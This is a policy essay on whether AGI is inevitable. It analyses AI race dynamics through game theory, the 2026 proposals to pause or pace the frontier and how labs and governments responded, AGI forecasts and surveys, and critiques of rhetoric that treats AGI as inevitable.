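A disaster might also hurt both companies, whoever caused it. If we take 2 points from each company whenever at least one of them races, A still needs to be more than 50% confident in B. But this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If we instead take 2 points from both companies for each racer, A does better by holding back even when B races, because it scores −1 instead of −2. A company that joins the race for safety's sake therefore has to believe that its participation adds little danger or makes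 the others more careful.

Both companies also have to believe in the danger. If B's leaders think the risk is negligible, B will race, and A should then race as well, however worried its own leaders are.

Verification, a way for each company to check what the other is doing, helps in both games. In the stag hunt, it gives each company reason to trust the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, because A gains by racing even if it is certain that B is holding back. But verification lets B respond if A races. Suppose the companies choose every month for a year whether to race, and a company that catches the other cheating races for the rest of the year. If neither cheats, each scores 36. If A cheats from the start and B finds out after a month, A scores only 4 + 11 × 2 = 26. A gains by cheating from the start only if it can hide it for more than six months.

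This calculation assumes that a secret head start of a month or two isn't enough to win outright. Developers would still gain by cheating in an agreement's last month, so the agreement needs either penalties or no fixed end date.

### From a pause to "pacing"

Between 2023 and 2026, people who worried about AI proposed slowing its development, pausing it and banning some of it. If AGI is five years away, a six-month pause would make it five and a half years away, and working at 80% of the present speed would make it six and a quarter. Preventing AGI altogether would require every developer capable of building it to hold back permanently.

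In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

The institute's October 2025 statement went further, proposing a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement. Such a ban could last forever, but it might not cover a system that only matched human abilities, so AGI could be developed without violating the ban.

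The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 asked for less, but it came from employees of leading AI companies. According to Axios, more than 1,200 of them urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

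The petition is good evidence that many of the people building AI don't think its pace is fixed. It is also evidence that they feel unable to change that pace without help from governments.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposals of any company leader. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And OpenAI's agents had been involved in a serious security incident, which Amodei thought more capable agents could have turned into a catastrophe. The plan has three steps:

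1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

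Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who works in a company every day could probably detect a forbidden training run within weeks, fast enough to make cheating unprofitable in the example above. But the evaluators would have to work at every company that might cheat.

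Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing in general. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

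Only the point about authoritarian states has much to do with whether a halt is feasible, and it applies only if democracies halt alone. The other two are reasons not to want a halt. Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". So he thinks at least one leading company could stop if its leaders saw a good enough reason. If the leaders of every other company and the governments behind them came to believe the same, it is not clear what would make stopping infeasible.

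In January, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei had called humanity's encounter with powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". In the November essay, he instead argues that the risks depend heavily on what developers and societies decide, but he mostly applies this to how people build AI, not whether they build it.

In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI, and Axios describes it as the first leading developer to do so. This is consistent with Amodei's later view if the mechanism is meant for emergencies, but Anthropic presumably thinks that such a pause could work.

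Critics think Amodei asks for too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei offers to slow to about 85, but Häggström thinks the driver should stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals feel pressure to copy them. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers inadequate. In terms of the games, he thinks adding another careful racer still increases the danger.

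### How rivals responded

Within a day of Amodei's September essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Musk, had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told reporters in the summer that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at Davos in January that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

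If these leaders mean what they say, they are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because they would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Their behaviour doesn't show which game they are in, since companies that distrust each other race in both. Leaders also risk little by talking about slowing down when nobody expects the others to agree. Martin adds that many people in the industry believe that if a technology is possible, somebody will sooner or later invent it. In a stag hunt, this fatalism can help to bring the technology about, because companies that expect others to race will race too.

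Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal on 30 November. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the two men want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

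In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and defend competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power. Even if every company accepted their proposal, AGI could arrive just as soon, because limits on how far AI may exceed people would not stop it from matching them.

Developers also have a financial reason not to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that AI stocks fell in September after the calls for a slowdown, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced a delay to its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter.

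### Washington and Beijing

The American government has shown that it can take a model off the market quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although President Trump's June executive order says that it creates no licensing requirement and instead sets up a voluntary framework for testing models. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by August but would not reveal its contents.

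The episode weakens the claim that governments have no power over the leading companies, although withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from training the next one.

Trump has mostly chosen not to use that power to slow development. On 29 September he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, and none of its layers limits how fast a company may train new models.

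The signatories interpreted the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict" and that safety is how companies earn trust. His argument supports making AI safer but not slowing its development, which could reduce Nvidia's sales. The outside auditors could eventually help verify a slowdown if the companies agreed to one.

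Talks with China have produced even less that anyone could verify. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. A few days later, Trump rejected calls to cooperate on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

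Chinese officials may nevertheless be taking the danger more seriously, which matters because the situation is a stag hunt only if both sides fear the danger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose comment appears in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. China's planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, but neither the essay nor the promise commits China to building AI more slowly.

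Anthropic, an American developer, argues that democracies must lead in AI and should use export controls on chips to keep Chinese companies from catching up. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to win the race rather than end it, which would make a joint slowdown harder to agree on.

### What had slowed by December 2026

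OpenAI was the first of the leading developers to slow some of its training. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the security incident in July and early signs that its coming Astra model might reach a critical level of skill in cyberattacks. In September, after another security failure, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost".

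OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI was evidently willing to give up a product that was nearly ready, but it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

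Anthropic's main delay is to pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January and may wait longer. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better programs for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

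The table shows how long the main interruptions were.

| Measure | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's two most advanced models withdrawn under export controls | 19 days |
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run | at least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial for Anthropic's position, but it would barely change the date of AGI. Häggström supposes that Anthropic has six more generations of models to go once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, so the 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days in total.

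Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days according to Parekh. Over six generations, the waits would add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or more that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers could keep working with their older models during each wait.

Other developers kept going. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Meta had introduced its most capable models in October. The day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent leap to AI improving itself, Constantin reports. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed particular runs and releases, but there was no sign that AI progress as a whole had slowed. Without the delays, it might have been slightly faster.

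None of these measures was meant to prevent AGI. They resemble biologists' short moratorium on recombinant DNA research more than the lasting ban on human cloning.

### How many developers would have to agree

A slowdown is easier to arrange if few companies can advance the technology. This is the central argument of *On Inevitability*, which asks how something so centralised could be inevitable. In August 2026 Borretti counted two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, each needing hundreds of billions of dollars to make slight progress. A small group of researchers moves between the leading companies, which have adopted similar methods at about the same time. Only America and China are in the race. Nuclear weapons once looked harder to contain, because countries as different as Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland wanted them, and even North Korea could build them.

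Borretti answers the objection that China would build superintelligence if America didn't by arguing that Chinese leaders can understand the danger as well as anyone, and that neither side gains by destroying itself. This implies that the two countries are in a stag hunt. The argument is a good reason to think cooperation is possible, but cooperation also requires the leaders to agree on how great the danger is, and each side to believe that the other is holding back.

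The more rivals a company has, the more it needs to trust each of them. Suppose that a company in the stag hunt will hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that all its rivals will, and that each rival has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With two rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 81%. With six it is 53%, but with seven it falls to 48%, so the company races.

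Borretti's count of two already looks too low. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's main index. Other companies are close behind, including some that let anyone download their models' weights (parameters). Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. Anthropic's six-week delay is about half the gap Raschka calculated.

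But these comparisons cover only publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI held back their releases, the measured gap would shrink even if their rivals made no extra progress. Rivals also have an easier task than the leaders because they can see which methods worked and can train their models on the leaders' outputs. They would lose both advantages if the leaders stopped.

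Computing power is another obstacle. In November, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate also suggests that outsiders could monitor part of an agreement, because a data centre of that size is hard to hide. They would still need inspectors to learn what the owners were training.

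Suppose the leaders are two years from AGI and stop today, and the followers are three months behind. If the followers could then advance at only a quarter of the leaders' speed, they would need eight years after catching up to reach AGI. An agreement among today's leaders could therefore delay AGI for far longer than any company has yet offered. But preventing AGI altogether would require the followers to join the agreement too, or to lose access to the chips they need.

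## Forecasts, surveys and claims of inevitability

Many people have tried to forecast when AGI will arrive, and those who call it inevitable often cite these forecasts. How much a forecast supports their case depends on what the forecasters assumed, especially about wars, bans and other events that could prevent AGI.

### Every task and every occupation

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and released the results in January 2024. Respondents had to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Together they gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation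 better and more cheaply than human workers. Together they gave that a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. Perhaps researchers who pictured a whole occupation, such as nursing, thought of difficulties they didn't consider when asked about "every task". Someone writing in 2026 could cite the same survey to show that machines will overtake people in 21 years or in 90.

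Both questions also set a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. A system that matched a typical adult at most cognitive tasks would still be far from doing every task better and more cheaply than every worker, so AGI could arrive long before either date.

The answers had changed a lot in a year. In 2022, 738 researchers had put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task by 2060 and every occupation by 2164. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but the nonrespondents' beliefs about AI are harder to check.

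Surveys of this kind have often asked respondents to set aside some of the things that could prevent human-level AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an earlier survey in which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median date for a 50% chance was 2050. That wording excludes a nuclear war but not a ban. AI Impacts' wording is less clear, since some respondents may have counted a treaty against AGI as a disruption of science and others may not. Either way, the results mainly concern what will happen if nothing interrupts progress.

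In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They could still have thought AGI likely if they expected someone to find a new approach soon. Developers have since changed their methods as well as the size of their models, so the survey may be out of date. Still, it is another reason to doubt that heavy spending makes AGI certain.

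### Forecasts from 2026

RAND (2025), with the Centre for Future Generations, judged it plausible that AI would match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, and thought this might happen sooner.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same people. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists the experts as leading AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May. That round defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least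 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Panellists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Because the date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 must be multiplied by 0.8, which implies an overall chance of about 40%.

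| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance does not pass 50% until about 2057, a date that is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier year, 2047. The other 20% covers every way AGI might not come, including technical failure, disaster and a lasting ban, as well as the possibility that the panel never agrees about what it sees. So the panel thought AGI likely this century but not inevitable.

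Several forecasters now expect it much sooner. In the autumn, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded by forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

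Their simpler methods extend recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. A fuller model, in which each advance speeds up the next, gives February 2027 in one version, but adding data on how slow the speed-up was in May makes that date later. Lifland and colleagues say METR's estimate surprised them. In August, even their fastest model gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Their new dates could therefore also be wrong, either too early or too late.

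The same group had already revised its forecasts in the spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had also written *AI 2027*, a scenario for how AI might develop. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By November, they thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

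Forecasters outside the group disagree about how much this matters. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that AI will probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Ege Erdil gave later dates, also in November 2026, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

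Erdil co-wrote the essay on Mechanize's website that calls full automation inevitable. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake people years earlier than Erdil does, yet they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants this and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. So people can believe that AGI is near without believing that nobody can stop it, and those with the shortest forecasts often think stopping is worth attempting.

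### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn such a forecast into an overall probability, we also need the chance of a slowdown. Let *q* be the chance that people prevent AGI. Then

P(AGI) = P(AGI | no prevention) × (1 − q) + P(AGI | prevention) × q

Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century if nobody intervenes, and there is a 20% chance that intervention prevents it for the whole century. The overall chance of AGI is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If half of that 20% instead consists of bans that collapse early enough to leave the chance of AGI at 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

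Two people can also give the same forecast for different reasons. One thinks AGI has a 90% chance of being built if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance of being prevented. The other thinks prevention is impossible but that the technology has a 28% chance of failing. Both forecasts are 72%, but the first person should think that an effective treaty could stop AGI, while the second should think that working on one is a waste of time. A forecast alone therefore doesn't show how much people's choices matter, even if it is close to 100%.

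### What the public expects and wants

The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports one of the few polls that separate what people want from what they think will happen. About 30% of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but very few thought nobody ever would. More people expected the government or technical limits to prevent superhuman AI than to prevent expert-level AI, but a majority still expected somebody to build superhuman AI. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it has an interest in showing that people are worried, though less obviously in showing that they expect superhuman AI to be built anyway.

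Even this poll asks whether superhuman AI *will* come, not whether people *could* stop it.

Other polls mainly measure what people want. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow its development but not stop it. More than half of the AI researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). These results make political pressure for a slowdown more likely, but they are weaker evidence that AGI will be permanently banned, since many of the same people want much milder limits.

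### Views of history behind the forecasts

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about the future of AI largely because they view history differently. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists", and divide them into a strong group, who think this is inevitable, and a weak group, who think it is probable. Sceptics disagree with both groups. Fisher and Severini think the dispute depends on three questions that nobody can settle scientifically: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate.

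The strong view is older than computers. In the early 20th century the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal output to predict that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that a radical break was coming, and that we could be more certain of this than of how it would happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has since argued that progress as a whole stays exponential because each technology grows quickly and levels off in an S-curve, but a new one always takes over.

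Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, thinks progress as a whole will level off too. But S-curves can also mislead. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72% of people, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

Exponential curves and S-curves are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose some measure of AI's ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. The S-curve in the table starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. If E is the exponential value, the S-curve's value is E / (1 + E/1,000).

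| Year | Exponential growth | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Five years of data could not distinguish the exponential curve from the S-curve. But for AGI, the height of the ceiling matters more than the shape of the curve. If human level is 300, exponential growth reaches it after 8.2 years and the S-curve after 8.7. If human level is 2,000, the S-curve never reaches it. Fisher and Severini therefore demand too much when they write that anyone who expects AGI must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. Even slow, steady progress would be enough if it went on long enough and no ceiling lay below human level.

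They also cite economists' evidence that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so maintaining the same rate of progress takes twice as much work. That would be a serious obstacle if only people did research, but if METR's estimate is right, AI is already doing some of the extra work.

Fisher and Severini make a stronger point about surveys. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But many of those experts may have got their expectations from writers like Vinge and Kurzweil. Only 31% of the people contacted for one survey replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. AI Impacts reduces this problem by choosing people by their publications, but researchers who have published in the same places may still have picked up the same assumptions from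 one another.

### How company leaders write about AGI

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds that both leaders reject the role of prophet but then make sweeping predictions, and that both describe AGI as the next stage of human progress. Barkett also finds that they mention risks without letting them change the conclusion, and make companies like their own seem necessary without discussing what those companies stand to earn.

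The second move is the most relevant to inevitability. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett argues that a path implies a destination that exists before anyone decides to go there. Altman also sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose to fund it and the rival methods they passed over.

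Barkett concludes that both essays present AGI as historically inevitable, but the quotations support a weaker conclusion. Altman lists human will among the things the path needs, and people could withhold it. Amodei writes that "this is where humanity was already headed", but he is referring to democracy and the rule of law, and he begins the sentence with "If not inevitably". It would be fairer to say that both men take AGI's arrival for granted and don't discuss whether anyone might decide against it.

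Barkett attributes the similarity to the position the two companies share, since rivals have good reason to sound different. He allows that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. A simpler possibility is that Altman and Amodei had seen the same results from increasingly large models and drawn the same conclusion. Barkett had only two essays, and none from a company in a comparable position that wrote differently, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Both men have since proposed limits on AI's development, so their position evidently doesn't prevent them from considering restraint.

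Close reading of this kind can show what a text claims, what it assumes and which alternatives it leaves out, but not whether AGI is inevitable, whether the writer is sincere or, as Barkett acknowledges, whether readers are persuaded. To test persuasion, researchers could randomly assign people to read an essay that treats AGI as certain or a version that presents it as a choice, then ask them whether a ban could work. They could also check whether investment rises after such essays appear, although other news would make the cause hard to isolate.

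The AI Now Institute is more concerned with who benefits. It argues that the promise of imminent AGI sustains investment in data centres, and that the belief that another company will build AGI anyway gives governments an excuse not to regulate. Almost any harm in the meantime also looks acceptable to someone who believes that AGI is certain and will solve everything. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate because he thought people wouldn't organise themselves to solve climate change and AGI had a better chance.

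Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such promises can last. Hype about a product fades if the product disappoints, but "deep hype" consists of promises about the whole of civilisation in an indefinite future. Nobody can check these promises now, so a disappointing year needn't discourage investors. This seems right about undated promises, but it applies less well to the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, who will be visibly wrong by 2029 if nothing like a superhuman AI researcher has appeared and nobody has slowed development.

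### How expectations can fulfil themselves

Barkett draws on sociologists who study expectations and argue that promising a technology can help bring it about. Investors who expect AGI pay for computers and salaries. Talented people join the companies that seem closest to it. The companies' progress makes the promise more believable, which attracts more money, and rivals begin to fear being left behind.

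Suppose investors will fund AGI research only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of success, and the chance is 70% with their money and 10% without it. They will be right if they all believe the chance is 70%, because they will invest, and also right if they all believe it is 10%, because they won't. The accuracy of the 70% forecast would therefore not show that AGI had been inevitable, since that accuracy depends on what investors believe. Fisher and Severini similarly think that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

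Belief can't make up for a method that doesn't work. In the 1980s the American government spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now says the programme failed even by its own standards.

A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. Lifland and colleagues published theirs quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they used it to argue for a pause. If governments believed the forecast and acted on it, AI would arrive later than predicted. The same prediction could lead an investor to buy shares in AI companies and a minister to restrict those companies. A belief that nothing can stop AGI doesn't have this effect, because it discourages people from trying to stop it.

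### Whether a speaker's interest matters

People who claim that human-level machine intelligence is inevitable often profit from the claim, but that doesn't make it false. A roofer who would be paid to replace a roof may still be right that it needs replacing.

A speaker's interest in a claim makes their word weaker evidence for it. Suppose a company leader would say "AGI is coming soon" 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Someone who thought the chance was 50% beforehand should raise it only to about 51%, but shouldn't lower it. If the leader gives an argument or publishes test results, listeners can check those without trusting the leader.

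Self-interest could also motivate both warnings about AI and dismissals of them. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who claimed that some company leaders warn about AI because regulation would protect them from competitors. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would benefit from less regulation. If self-interest were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject both the warnings and Andreessen's dismissal of them.

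AI company leaders' recent predictions have been more accurate than their critics might expect. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Todd found that people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised would arrive in 6 months would take 6 to 18 months.

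Other evidence suggests that forecasters have been too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

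These results are a good reason to take company leaders' dates seriously, but they are much weaker support for claims of inevitability. Todd could score the leaders because they had said what AI would do and roughly when. The claim that AGI would have come whatever people did depends on what would have happened if people had chosen differently, which nobody can check.
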